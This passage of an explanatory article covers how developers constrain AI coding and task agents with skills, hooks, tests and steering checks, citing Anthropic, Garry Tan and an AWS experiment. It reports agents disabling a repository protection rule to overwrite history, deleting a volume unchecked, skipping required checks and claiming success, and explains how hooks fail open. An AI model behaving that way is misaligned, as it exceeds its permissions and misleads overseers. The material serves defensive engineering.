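For destructive changes and large batches, Anthropic has the check run before the action, a pattern it calls plan-validate-execute. For example, an agent that has to update 50 fields in a PDF form from a spreadsheet first writes the intended changes to a file, `changes.json`. A script checks this file for problems such as fields that don't exist or values that conflict, and the agent can correct the plan as often as necessary without touching the form. It applies the changes only after the plan passes. A team could extend the migration skill in the same way, with the agent saving its planned database commands to a file and a script rejecting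 any plan that deletes a table.

### What the skill leaves uncertain

The skill fixes the text of the command, but the agent still has to open the skill, run the command unaltered and read the result correctly, and none of these steps is certain.

Anthropic's guide gives an example of how the middle step can fail. An agent writes a query for a regional sales report and doesn't exclude test accounts, even though the skill contains that rule. The guide suggests making the rule more prominent or changing "always filter" to "MUST filter". Stronger wording probably helps, but for critical checks Anthropic advises bundling a script: "Code is deterministic; language interpretation isn't." Claude Code's documentation adds that when a skill seems to stop influencing the model during a session, its text is usually still in the context and the model is choosing other approaches.

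How the agent reads the result is harder to control, because it may treat a warning as harmless or report success after skipping the check. The invented skill leaves less to interpretation by making success depend on one word, OK. `migrate.py` could reduce this further by running the final check itself and returning an error code if the check fails.

Anthropic recommends testing separately whether the agent opens the skill and whether the result is right. An author should run realistic requests in fresh sessions, with and without the skill, because the session where the skill was written contains information that the instructions may lack. *The Complete Guide* suggests using 10 to 20 requests to test whether the agent opens the skill, with a target of 90%, and running the same request three to five times to check consistency. Anthropic calls these targets rough benchmarks.

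Five runs are too few for a migration. If an agent alters the command in one run out of twenty, it will pass all five runs with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. An author would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For a rare but serious mistake, blocking the wrong command takes less work than establishing by testing that the agent never issues it.

### How Anthropic uses its own skills

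Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (June 2026), by staff member Thariq Shihipar, describes practice inside the company, which has hundreds of skills in active use. Shihipar considers a list of known pitfalls, headed "Gotchas", the most valuable part of any skill. One example concerns a subscriptions table to which the software only adds rows. The correct row is the one with the highest version number, not the latest creation date. In another example, the staging system reports success even when it hasn't processed a payment notification, so the agent has to check a different table for the real state.

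A capable model can't work out such facts from general knowledge, and a wrong guess produces a query that runs without an error. Authors add to these lists as agents make mistakes. According to Shihipar, most of Anthropic's best skills began as a few lines and a single pitfall.

Skills that verify finished work had the most measurable effect on output quality, and Shihipar suggests that it can be worth having an engineer spend a whole week making them excellent. One such skill goes through an online checkout with test cards and confirms that the invoice ends up in the right state. Others have the agent record a video of what it tested. The article gives no figures for the improvement, and Anthropic sells the product, so the claim is informed testimony more than evidence.

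Shihipar also warns against "railroading" the agent with instructions that are too specific. People reuse a skill in situations its author didn't imagine, and since Claude generally tries to follow instructions, it may follow one that no longer fits. This warning is consistent with the migration example because both follow from the rule about fragility. An exact command is justified when departing from it can destroy data, but for most other work the agent needs the relevant facts and room to adapt.

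Even Anthropic's skills for risky operations mix freedom with fixed steps. In one type, the agent looks for storage volumes and other resources that no longer seem to belong to anything. It posts the list to the team's chat, waits, and deletes them only after a user confirms. The agent can investigate however it likes, but it must follow the last steps in order. The wait gives colleagues time to object that a volume is still in use.

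### From a request to a check

Some of Anthropic's skills also contain hooks. A user about to work on a production system can type `/careful`. For the rest of the session, a hook blocks shell commands that include `rm -rf`, `DROP TABLE`, a forced push to a code repository or `kubectl delete`, which removes parts of a running system. Shihipar writes that having it on all the time "would drive you insane", since these commands are often legitimate in development. Another skill, `/freeze`, blocks edits outside one folder. It helps when an agent meant to add logging keeps "fixing" unrelated code.

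The migration skill could use the same mechanism to enforce its central instruction. Its author would add a hook to the frontmatter that runs a short program before every shell command:

```
import json, sys

ALLOWED = "python scripts/migrate.py --verify --backup"
command = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"]["command"]

if "migrate" in command and command != ALLOWED:
    print("Run exactly: " + ALLOWED, file=sys.stderr)
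    sys.exit(2)
```

Suppose the backup fails and the agent tries again without it. Before running anything, Claude Code sends the hook a description of the call, which in essence looks like this:

```
{"tool_name": "Bash",
 "tool_input": {"command": "python scripts/migrate.py --verify"}}
```

The program finds the word "migrate", determines that the command differs from the permitted one, and exits with code 2. Claude Code then cancels the call and passes the message to the agent as an error. The agent could ignore the skill's instruction, "Do not change it or add flags", but the hook enforces it on every shell command in the session. The hook would also have blocked the `prisma migrate diff` command from the July incident. However, it blocks some harmless commands too, such as one that only displays the contents of `migrate.py`.

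Anthropic's *Hooks reference* goes through the same sequence for a hook that blocks `rm -rf`, and lists several ways a hook can fail. Claude Code blocks a call on exit code 2, but not on exit code 1, which most programs use to signal an error. If the hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, Claude Code normally lets the call through. A typo in the program above could therefore disable the protection, with only a notice in the session's transcript. Developers can prevent this by setting the hook's `onFailure` option to "block". For a rule without exceptions, Anthropic recommends the permission system over a hook's built-in command filter, which it calls "best-effort".

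A skill's hooks also start only when the user or the agent opens the skill, so if neither opens the migration skill, the agent works without its instructions or its check. This matters less for `/careful`, because the user turns it on deliberately. A team that wants the migration check in every session can put it in the project's settings, where it runs whether or not the skill is open. Even then, matching the text of a command can't catch every harmful effect.

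### Defects in published skills

Two studies from 2026 compared published skills with advice of this kind, and both found that nearly all the skills depart from it. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examined 238 skills from popular code repositories and found "skill smells" in all but one, with an average of 10.5 per skill. The name comes from "code smell", a programming term for a sign of poor quality that may or may not cause a fault.

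To define the smells, the researchers searched the web for advice on writing skills, kept 29 sources and extracted 26 recommendations, settling disagreements by majority. A skill has a smell if it violates one of the recommendations. Most of the smells are omissions. The most common, at 94%, is the lack of text to discourage the agent from finding reasons to skip a required step. The detector also found no validation step in 69% of the skills, and no script for work that a script would do better in 66%.

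The figure is over 99% in large part because there are so many checks. If 26 independent checks each flagged only 16% of files, about 1% of files would pass them all. The detector, which uses simple rules for five smells and a language model for the other 21, also makes mistakes. On 53 files that the researchers labelled by hand, its precision was 0.79, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

The migration skill has one of the smells, "Series of Commands", because it prescribes exactly which steps to run and in which order. The detector found this smell in 62% of files. Fixed steps are probably a defect in a code review skill, but in the migration skill they are deliberate and protect the data. A checklist that ignores how fragile a task is will count them as a defect in both.

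Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined a much larger and less selective sample of 138,133 files from 20,556 repositories. They applied 31 automatic checks, based on the official specification, published guidance and security research, and found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, with an average of 2.5 per file. That average is far lower than in the smaller study, mainly because Hong and colleagues looked largely for useful parts that were missing, while many of Zhang and colleagues' checks were for unwanted content.

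The defects vary in seriousness. In 52.3% of the files, the description didn't explain when to use the skill, which could keep an agent from opening it. In 44.3%, the author repeated the skill's name as a heading, which wastes a few tokens. Serious problems were rarer. About 5.8% of the files contained credentials, private file paths or flags that bypass a safety check, and 4.7% contained unguarded destructive commands or suppressed errors. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their result as "92% of skills are broken".

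They measured the effect of only one kind of defect. They built a search index from the descriptions of 20,000 skills and checked whether a query derived from a skill's metadata returned that skill first. The search succeeded for 88.5% of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6% of those with defective ones. When they built the queries from names and file paths alone, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. The index only matched words, whereas a language model may recognise a skill whose description uses different words from the request, so the gap could be smaller in real use.

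The evidence on the other defects is indirect. Zhang and colleagues collected complaints from GitHub about skills that never opened, skills published with working passwords for online services, and a set of 28 skills that delayed an agent's start by more than four minutes. These complaints show that some defects cause trouble, but not how often. Hong and colleagues call the effect of individual smells on agents an open question. They also followed 142 skills across revisions and found that skill authors rarely removed a smell. Those authors may not have known about the smells or may have seen no harm from them.

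Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 200 defective skills with a list of each one's defects, and it fixed 58.4% of them. They did not measure whether agents worked better with the repaired skills. A direct test would run the same tasks before and after the repair.

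## Two repeated errors turned into scripts and tests

To keep an agent from repeating a mistake, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has it write a skill, a script and a set of tests, rather than just adding a line to a list of pitfalls. Tan published the method on X on 22 April 2026, and gu-log (2026) and RDCO's *How to really stop your agents from making the same mistakes* (2026) retell his article in detail. The article begins with two errors that his personal agent, which runs on OpenClaw, made in the same week.

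### An old trip and a meeting in 28 minutes

Tan asked the agent for the date of a business trip he had taken to Singapore about ten years earlier. The agent queried the live calendar service, which rejected the request because the date was too far back. It searched Tan's email and found nothing conclusive, then tried the calendar again with different settings and was rejected again. After five minutes it searched the files on its own machine, which included 3,146 calendar files covering 2013 to 2026, and found the trip immediately.

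The agent also told Tan that his next meeting was in 28 minutes, when it was 88 minutes away. It had converted the time from UTC, the international reference time, to California time without running any code. A script that gave the right answer, `context-now.mjs`, already existed.

Daylight saving time would account for the missing hour. In the script's sample output, it is 07:38 in California and the meeting is 88 minutes away, so the meeting starts at about 09:06, or 16:06 UTC. California is seven hours behind UTC in April and eight hours behind in winter. Subtracting the winter offset from 16:06 gives 08:06, which is 28 minutes after 07:38.

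### Judgment and fixed computation

Tan attributes both errors to the agent reasoning through tasks that ordinary code should do. He divides an agent's work into "latent" work, which needs a model's judgment, such as working out what a vague request means, and "deterministic" work, which is a fixed computation. The two tasks the agent got wrong, searching files for a word and subtracting one time from another, are both deterministic.

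The diagnosis fits the meeting error better than the trip error. In the trip case, the agent's search of the local files worked as soon as it ran, but the agent had chosen to search somewhere else first. That choice is a judgment, and Tan's fix replaces it with a fixed order.

*Garry Tan's Thin Harness, Fat Skills* (2026) summarises an earlier essay in which Tan uses a dinner to illustrate the division of work between model and algorithm. A model can seat eight guests with their personalities in mind, but its plan for 800 looks plausible and is wrong. Tan proposes that the model invent themes and an algorithm assign the seats. In the conference talk *Every company should have a Brain*, Tan (2026) adds that a plan of that size has to be stored outside the model's context, while the model should decide why two people should meet.

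The division also affects speed. Tan's project GBrain sends deterministic jobs to a queue that runs code without a model, and sends jobs that need judgment to additional agents. According to the project's README on GitHub, the queue fetched and saved a month of Tan's social media posts in 753 milliseconds, while an agent given the same task failed to start within ten seconds. The server was also handling 19 scheduled jobs, so the agent's failure may be due more to that load than to the method.

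### The two fixes

The first fix is a skill called `calendar-recall`. Its rule reserves the live calendar for future events and the last 48 hours, and sends all older events to the local files first. The agent itself wrote the script that searches them:

```
node scripts/calendar-recall.mjs search "Singapore"
```

The search takes a keyword and returns the matching days with their events. For "Singapore", it lists two days in May 2016, beginning with the flight on 7 May. It takes less than 100 milliseconds and uses neither a model nor the network. The agent still has to choose the keyword, and "Singapore" would miss an entry that named only a hotel. The rule is also unclear about whether the agent may try the live calendar when the local search finds nothing. The word "first" suggests that it may, but the rest of the rule forbids it.

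The second skill, `context-now`, tells the agent to run the existing script before it makes any statement that depends on the time, and never to convert time zones in its head. The script takes 50 milliseconds, and its output in essence looks like this:

```
{"now": "2026-04-21T07:38:12-07:00",
 "upcomingEvents": [{"minutesUntil": 88}]}
```

The script has already done the subtraction, so the agent only has to copy the number. But the script existed before the error, so this fix adds only an instruction. *Teach Agents Through Tools* argues that when an agent is repeatedly confused, the project often lacks a command or a check, not another instruction. That describes the calendar search quite well, but in the case of the meeting, the agent had the command and didn't use it.

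### Testing the script

Writing the skill and writing the script are the first two steps of a ten-step checklist, and Tan doesn't call something a skill until it has passed all ten. He complains that products for testing agents, such as LangChain's LangSmith, provide the tools but no guidance on what to test, in what order, or when testing is complete.

Steps three to five test the script and its output. Unit tests run each function on prepared data and catch small faults, such as dropping events with unusual characters in the location or returning nothing for a leap-year date. Tan's 179 unit tests run in under two seconds. Integration tests use real services and real data, which includes malformed lines and events that run past midnight. A second model uses written criteria to score what code can't grade, such as whether a calendar summary is useful.

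One unit test gives `context-now` a time three minutes before the clocks change and checks that the result doesn't jump by an hour. gu-log calls this the exact "28 minutes" bug, but the script had the right answer that morning and the model made the mistake, so the test would presumably have passed.

### Why a correct guess should fail

A different test does check for the model's mistake. It is one of 35 evaluations of the `context-now` skill that run every day. In it, a user whose flight leaves in 45 minutes asks whether they will make it to the airport. The agent passes only if it runs `context-now.mjs` before it answers. If it works out the time itself, it fails, even if it gets the time right.

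A correct answer is weak evidence of a reliable method. If an agent converts times by always subtracting eight hours, a test that checks whether it ran the script would fail on the first day, but a test that checks only its answers would pass all winter, until the clocks changed in March and the agent was an hour off.

Checking whether the agent ran the script also exposes random errors sooner than checking its answer. Suppose an agent skips the script in 20% of runs and guesses correctly in 90% of those. A test that checks the answer fails in 2% of runs, so it has about a 51% chance of failing at least once in 35 runs. A test that checks for the script fails in 20% of runs, so it is almost certain to fail at least once in the same number of runs.

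The harness's log records which commands the agent ran, so plain code can do this check without a second model. But the test accepts only one method. If Tan later had the harness supply the current time automatically, an agent that used that time would answer correctly but fail the test.

### Testing that a request reaches the right skill

Tan's agent finds its skills through a table in AGENTS.md, which he calls a resolver. Each entry links a kind of request to a skill. Step six adds an entry for the new skill, and step seven tests it. Tan has more than 50 test cases, each pairing a request with the skill that should open. For example, "What time is my meeting" should open `context-now`, and "find my 2016 trip" should open `calendar-recall`.

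The right skill may fail to open because its entry doesn't match the user's words, so Open Skill Index's *Gbrain skillify*, a copy of Tan's instructions for the method, tells authors to use phrases that users really type. Or the wrong skill may open because entries overlap. For example, "What's on my calendar tomorrow" could match three of Tan's skills, but only `calendar-check` is right.

A complete routing test has two layers, as RDCO explains. Code checks that the table contains the right entry, and then a model receives the request and has to pick the skill. Tessl's *functional-area-resolver*, another skill from Tan's project, reports a test of the second layer from May 2026. The project compared a table of 270 rows with a version half the size, which grouped the skills into 13 areas and listed the names of the skills in each. Three Anthropic models each routed 20 requests three times:

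| Model | 270 rows | 13 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 88.3% |

The names seem to matter a great deal, because Sonnet's score fell to 41.7% with a version that left them out. But the evidence for the new layout is weaker than it looks in the table. The 20 requests came from the same release as the layouts, and on five requests the project had written before the layouts, every model scored 100% with both the long table and the grouped one.

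These scores also count any skill in the right area as correct. If `calendar-recall` and the live calendar skill are in the same area, an agent that repeated the original error by checking the live calendar for the Singapore trip would count as a success.

### Duplicate and unreachable skills

After a month, Tan had more than 40 skills and nobody was maintaining the table. For step eight he built a program, `check-resolvable`, that follows the path from the table to each skill and then to its script. Its first run found six skills the agent couldn't reach, about 15% of the total. One tracked flights, but a question about a flight didn't lead to it. Adding the missing entries took an hour.

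The program now runs every week. It also checks that each script can run and that no two skills have overlapping triggers. Several skills can cover one subject if their jobs are distinct, so four calendar skills pass if their triggers don't overlap.

The program has also made mistakes. According to *fix* (garrytan-agents, 2026), a correction submitted to the project in May, the program had flagged 187 of 224 skills as unreachable because it read a short routing file with about 40 entries instead of the main one, which had more than 200. After the correction, it found 200 skills reachable, so 163 of the 187 warnings had been false.

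The other 24 were real gaps, although some of those skills were only for internal use. These gaps make up about 11% of the total, whereas the GBrain README claims that the method produces "zero orphaned skills" in practice. A weekly report evidently doesn't keep the table complete unless somebody acts on it. Entries go missing partly because people maintain the table by hand. A harness that lists every skill's description automatically avoids most of these gaps, but it can still confuse two skills with similar descriptions.

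### Testing the whole path

Step nine gives the agent the question it originally got wrong and checks that it runs `calendar-recall.mjs`, gets the right date and presents it properly. This test can fail even when all the earlier ones pass, because the agent may ignore a correct skill and improvise.

The last step concerns where skills save information. Tan found that 10 of the 13 skills that write to his knowledge base were putting pages in the wrong folder, because each had its own fixed path. The skills now read a shared set of filing rules before saving a page, and he reports no misfiled pages since. Filing also affects the calendar fix, because a local search finds only what is in the folders it searches.

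### Keeping a repaired skill from getting worse

A regression test reruns a case that once failed, so that a later change can't bring the fault back unnoticed. Software teams commonly add one for every bug they fix, and Tan wants the same habit for agents. He suggests finding missed cases by searching old conversations for places where the user swore at the agent.

Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, Apache Magpie's *Debugging a skill* advises running a failing case at least five times. It treats a pass rate above 90% as usually acceptable for a quick check and a rate below 70% as worth fixing. Five runs can easily miss a rare fault like the one in the migration skill, but each daily run of Tan's tests is another chance to catch one.

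Tessl's *skillify*, a later version of Tan's instructions with 15 steps, adds a rule that an edited skill must score at least as well as the previous version. Three models from different companies score the skill's output. The edit fails if the overall score falls or the score on any one criterion drops by more than 0.5. Such scores vary from run to run, so an edit that made no difference would fail nearly half the time, and a lucky score would make it harder for the next edit to pass. The rule exempts pure bug fixes in code if new tests fully cover them.

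This is a lot of work for a small mistake. The later version makes a skill only if someone will use it at least twice, it contains more than 20 lines of logic, and users have a clear phrase for requesting it. *Teach Agents Through Tools* similarly advises against building a tool for a single confusion.

### Whether the errors can still happen

gu-log describes a bug that has gone through the ten steps as "structurally impossible to recur". That is nearly true of the arithmetic in the script, which has tests to catch a faulty edit. But the arithmetic in the script was already right when the agent announced the meeting. The agent failed to run it, and the new skill only tells it to. The instruction makes the error less likely and the daily tests may reveal that it has returned, but neither stops the agent from giving Tan a wrong time.

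Tan could set the harness to run `context-now.mjs` whenever a message arrives and add the output to the context. The agent could then no longer skip the script, although it could still misread the result. This would add 50 milliseconds and a few tokens per message. A hook that blocks forbidden commands wouldn't help, because the agent converted the time without running a script or issuing any other command.

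Code can also write the time into the answer instead of the model. Tessl's copy of the instructions includes an example where a travel skill gave the wrong weekday for a date. In the repaired version, a function works out the weekday from the date and time zone, and the formatting code inserts it into the text. This works well for a document with a fixed layout but is harder in open conversation. The harness could search a draft reply for phrases such as "in 28 minutes" and send the draft back to the model if the script hadn't run, but it would miss "in just under half an hour" unless the developer had thought of that wording.

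The calendar error did involve tool calls, so a limit outside the model can prevent it. *Entries for 2026* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, where a rule can forbid anyone to overwrite a project's history. An agent whose token can edit the rules will often switch this one off, overwrite the history and switch the rule on again. With a token that can't edit the rules, it gets an error and has to ask. But the live calendar had already refused Tan's agent twice, and each time the agent tried something else, so a refusal would have to include where to look.

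Giving the agent one calendar tool instead of two sources might work better. Code inside the tool would compare the date with the 48-hour limit and search either the local files or the live service. The agent would still have to supply an approximate date, but it could no longer pick the wrong source.

### Evidence and the comparison with self-written skills

The evidence for the method comes from one user's account. It gives no rate for either error before or after the fixes and has no comparison group, such as the same agent with a one-line instruction and no tests. RDCO treats Tan's figures as self-reported and notes that the article promotes GBrain, though the software is free. A fair comparison would test one model on the same few hundred questions about time with no fix, with the instruction alone, with the full skill, and with the time already in its context.

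Tan contrasts his method with Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, which can create, change and delete its own skills after a difficult task or after recovering from an error. He admires this but objects that Hermes doesn't test the results. An agent might write a skill called `deploy-k8s` on Monday and another called `kubernetes-deploy` on Thursday, with no rule for which to use. Another skill might have such a weak description that the agent never opens it. According to gu-log, the comparison is slightly unfair because Nous designed its skills mainly to be portable.

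Tan's agent also writes most of its skills. After an hour spent getting a connection between two web services to work, he told it to remember the solution and "skillify it", and it produced the skill, the tests and the table entry. So the methods differ less in who writes the skill than in who decides to keep it and what happens afterwards. With Tan's method, a person decides and tests keep running. But if the agent misunderstood the problem, it can put the same misunderstanding into both the skill and the tests. Tan warns about one form of this in his instructions, a test that contains its own copy of the code and so never checks the real code.

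Tests matter most when something outside the skill changes. Tan describes a skill that works when the agent writes it but returns nonsense six weeks later because an external service has changed its data format. The skill still opens and the script still runs, so without an integration test, someone has to notice the bad output to discover the problem.

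## The library renewal experiment

Tan repaired his agent's errors with several measures at once, so we can't tell from his account how much each contributed. An experiment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes closer to separating such effects. *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* describes building the same agent in five ways and running each version 600 times. The post, by AWS senior engineer Clare Liguori, appears on the website of Strands Agents, the company's open-source toolkit for building agents.

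### One task and four rules

The agent renews library books. It has five tools, which return the user's library card number, list the books the user has borrowed, report whether a book is active or recalled, renew a book, and send a confirmation email. It must follow four rules:

1. Before a renewal, look up the card number and check that the library hasn't recalled the book. After the renewal, send a confirmation.
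2. Renew for at most 30 days.
3. Use the user's real card number in the renewal request.
4. Keep every message positive and encouraging about learning.

In the SE Radio interview *Clare Liguori on the AWS Strands SDK for AI Agents* (2026), Liguori says that rules like these match what companies want when they automate business processes. A bank, for example, needs its agent to verify an applicant's income before approving a loan.

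Each version ran 100 times in each of six scenarios. One was an ordinary renewal. In the other five, the user asked to renew for 90 days, wanted to renew a recalled book, gave the wrong card number, told the agent to be rude, or only asked which books they had borrowed.

The post doesn't name the model, but Liguori told SE Radio that it was GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dates the open-weight model to August 2025. Liguori chose it partly to show that a cheap model can be reliable if code corrects it.

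### Five ways to build the agent

The baseline version received one sentence, "You are a helpful librarian", and the tools. Another version added a short summary of the four rules.

A longer version used a standard operating procedure, or SOP, which takes the agent through the task step by step. Agent SOPs use the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY in the sense of RFC 2119, a 1997 document for authors of internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that the agent may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Part of an SOP for the library could look like this (the wording is invented):

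```
Step 2: Check the book
- You MUST call get_book_status for this book before renew_book.
- If the status is RECALLED, you MUST NOT renew the book.
- You SHOULD explain the reason to the user.
- You MAY suggest another book on the same subject.
```

Amazon's teams have written thousands of these procedures, for jobs from code review to incident response. An SOP reads much like the body of a skill, but in this test the agent had the whole text from the start of every run and didn't have to decide to open it.

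The workflow version split the job among several agents in a graph. Each node is an agent with its own instructions and tools, and the edges fix the order in which the agents run. Liguori doesn't print the library graph, but Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents* includes a smaller one that reports on alarms in a company's cloud systems. One agent lists the active alarms, a second fetches the logs for each, and a third writes the report. The model can't skip fetching the logs, because code sets the order of the steps.

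The last version used steering hooks, which run just before a tool call or just after the model writes a reply. Strands Agents' *Steering* lists three outcomes for a hook that runs before a call. Proceed lets the call run, Guide cancels it and sends the model a message, and Interrupt pauses for a person. After a reply, the hook can accept the text or discard it and have the model try again.

The hook in the migration skill compared one command with one permitted text. A steering hook can also read a ledger, which records each earlier tool call in the session with its arguments, times, status and result. The rule "check the book before you renew it" depends on an earlier call, so a hook with access only to the pending call can't enforce it. Strands provides the ledger, though Liguori told SE Radio that a developer could build one from ordinary hooks.

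The library agent had four steering hooks. One checked renewals, one checked that the agent had sent a confirmation, and two checked tone. At least one of the tone hooks used a second model to judge the text. The agent also had general rules in its prompt, so the hooks only had to act when the agent broke one.

The 30-day limit was in a separate AWS service, AgentCore Policy, which checks tool calls from outside the agent. AWS documents a similar rule that allows a call only if an argument named `coverage_amount` is at most 1,000,000. By default, the service logs violations without blocking them, so calls over the limit still go through until a developer switches it to enforcement.

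### Pass rates and costs

*GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a page on a Princeton benchmark site, lists the model's price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The table's last column applies those prices to Liguori's token counts.

| Version | Pass rate | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 | $0.52 |
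| Short instructions | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 | $0.61 |
| SOP | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 | $1.76 |
| Steering hooks | 100% | 3,346 | 598 | $0.86 |
| Workflow graph | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 | $1.14 |

The baseline's score mostly confirms that the task needs instructions. Without them, no model could infer that this library limits renewals to 30 days or expects a confirmation email.

The SOP did almost as well as the hooks and required no code, and Liguori recommends SOPs for products where a developer can't add steering hooks. They cost more because the harness resends the whole conversation each time the model chooses an action. If a renewal takes six choices, the SOP's 7,550 extra input tokens mean its text is only about 1,250 tokens longer than the short instructions. Some providers charge less for text repeated between requests, which would narrow the cost gap, but a procedure with thirty steps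 would widen it.

Liguori attributes the extra input tokens in the steering version to the messages that corrected the agent. She doesn't say whether the count includes the judge's calls. If it doesn't, steering uses somewhat more tokens than the table shows. The judge also adds a delay, since the user waits while a second model reads the reply.

### The graph's missing branch

The graph's total is lower than that of the short instructions, but the results by scenario give a different picture:

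| Scenario | No instructions | Short instructions | SOP | Steering hooks | Workflow graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 90 days requested | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Recalled book | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong card number | 0% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Request to be rude | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Question about borrowed books | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

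Of the graph's 115 failures, 98 came from the scenario in which users only asked which books they had. Liguori had designed the graph for renewals, and it had no path for a question. In the other five scenarios, the graph passed 96.6% of runs, while the short instructions passed 79%. Most of the graph's remaining failures were about tone.

The ranking therefore depends on how often users ask questions. Suppose a share w of requests are questions and the other five scenarios divide the rest equally. The overall pass rate is then 0.966(1 − w) + 0.02w with the graph and 0.79(1 − w) + w with the short instructions. These are equal when w is about 15%. In the test w was 16.7%, just above that point, so the graph ranked last among the versions with instructions. If only 5% of requests were questions, the pass rate would be about 92% with the graph and 80% with the short instructions.

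Liguori acknowledges that an extra node could sort questions from renewals. If that node worked perfectly, the graph's total would rise to about 97%. She objects that users also combine the two, as in "What books do I have? Renew all of them", and that each such case complicates the graph. Liguori told SE Radio that graphs also lose information between nodes, because each agent receives only part of the previous one's information. Structure that helps a weak model may also limit a stronger one. She had seen this in an earlier AWS product, where removing an elaborate system for choosing the model's background material made the answers more accurate.

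Brooker (2026), another AWS engineer, views workflows more favorably, calling them "faster, cheaper, and simpler" when the steps are known. Liguori's graph workflow costs more than steering in the table, but every node in it is an agent that writes text, which explains the high number of output tokens. Liguori didn't test a workflow in ordinary code, which would need a model only to understand the request and could look up the card, check the book, renew it and send a standard email without one.

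### Steps the agent left out

With short instructions, the agent failed 105 of its 600 runs, mostly by omitting a step. In 43% of the failures, it renewed the book without checking its status. In 40%, it renewed the book but didn't send the confirmation.

The short prompt did include the sentence "Recalled books cannot be renewed," but the agent had to infer from this fact that it should look up the book's status. An agent that assumes a book is available can renew it without contradicting anything in its prompt. The PocketOS agent made a similar assumption when it deleted a volume without looking up which environment used it. An SOP removes the need for this inference by specifying which tool to call and when.

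Liguori suggests that the confirmations were missing because the agent treated the task as complete once it had renewed the book. The logs can show only that the call is missing, but her explanation is plausible, since the user asked for a renewal and only the developer asked for an email. She saw the same omission in other models, in some of them consistently.

In the scenarios meant to test something else, most failures also came from skipping an ordinary step. When users gave a wrong card number, 43 of 100 runs failed, but the agent used the wrong number in only about six. When users asked for rudeness, 36 runs failed, but the agent was rude in only about three. The same agent failed only 13 of its 100 ordinary renewals, so unusual requests may make routine steps easier to miss.

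The agent's replies would not reveal a skipped check, because most books aren't recalled and the user gets a cheerful message about a successful renewal whether or not the agent checked. As with Tan's clock script, a test has to examine the tool calls.

### A blocked call, step by step

The post prints the code of the hook that checks renewals, so it is possible to follow a call through it. Suppose a user gives the card number 4471, but their real number is 8820. (These values are invented.) The agent looks up the user and the book, then uses the number from the user's message anyway. In essence, it proposes this call:

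```
{"name": "renew_book",
 "input": {"book": "A", "library_card_number": "4471"}}
```

Before the call runs, Strands gives it to the hook along with the ledger, which contains two relevant entries:

```
get_user_info     success   library_card_number: 8820
get_book_status   success   status: ACTIVE
```

The hook checks only renewal calls. This call is a renewal, so the hook first confirms that the ledger contains a successful status check, then that it contains no RECALLED result. It then compares the card number in the call with the one from `get_user_info`. They differ, so it returns Guide with the message "Wrong library card. Use 8820 instead."

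Strands cancels the call and adds the message to the model's context. The agent proposes the renewal again with 8820, the hook runs the same checks, and this time it returns Proceed. If the agent then tries to finish without sending a confirmation, another hook sends it a message that the task isn't done yet.

The message contains the correct number, so the model only has to copy it. Some violations can't be corrected, though. If the library has recalled the book, the agent has to give up and tell the user. Developers can limit the number of retries in case the agent keeps trying.

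Oracle's *Notebook 51 steering* describes a hook with the same three outcomes, but its Guide outcome lets the call through and adds a note for the agent to read. If a developer moved the library rules to Oracle's framework and kept the word "guide", the agent would renew the book on the wrong card.

### A check that is wrong every time

Deterministic hooks run the same way each time, from which Liguori concludes that rules which pass a developer's tests "will hold for every invocation in production". But the code may not express the rule correctly, and the printed hook has two faults that the six scenarios would not reveal.

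The first fault is in how the hook decides whether the agent has checked the book. It searches the ledger for a successful call to `get_book_status`, and a single such call is enough, whichever book it was about. Nothing connects the check to the book in the renewal request. The next part of the code has the same problem in reverse, since it blocks the renewal if any book in the ledger is recalled. Take a user with two books, A, which is active, and B, which the library has recalled:

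| Books checked so far | Proposed renewal | Hook's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Allow | Allow |
| A | B | Allow | Block |
| A and B | A | Block | Allow |
| A and B | B | Block | Block |

The hook will be wrong in the second and third rows on every run. In the third row, it also returns the message "Cannot renew a RECALLED book" to the agent, so the agent may tell the user that A is recalled.

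If the user asks to renew everything, the result depends on the order the model chooses. An agent that checks and renews A before checking B gets the right result, one that checks both books first can't renew either, and one that checks only A renews both. The deterministic check has therefore left the outcome as variable as before, on a request very like the one Liguori uses to show the limits of the graph. The problem can also arise across separate requests, because a hook's record "persists across calls", according to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_plugins.steering.core.handler*, so a check from earlier in the session still counts.

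The second fault is that the hook compares card numbers only if the ledger contains a successful call to `get_user_info`. If the agent never makes that call and uses the number the user typed, the hook returns Proceed. The steering agent still passed all 100 runs with a wrong card number. It may have looked up the user every time because its prompt told it to, or the full code, which the post links to on GitHub, may contain a check that the printed version lacks.

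Both faults are easy to fix. The ledger records each call's arguments, so the hook can check only the latest status of the book being renewed. It can also refuse a renewal when there is no record of the user's card. A unit test with two books would have caught the first fault, and a test with an empty user record would have caught the second. Once a developer fixes such a fault and adds the test, it stays fixed, which adding another sentence to a prompt can't guarantee.

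A simpler hook can have the same kind of fault. *Stop Putting Behavioral Rules in Your Agent's Prompt*, by samfoy, gives the example of a hook that blocks `git push --force`, a command that can overwrite a project's history, and returns a message recommending the safer `--force-with-lease`. But the hook's pattern, `git push.*--force`, also matches the safer command. As written, the hook would block the agent every time it tried the recommended command.

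### How much weight the result can bear

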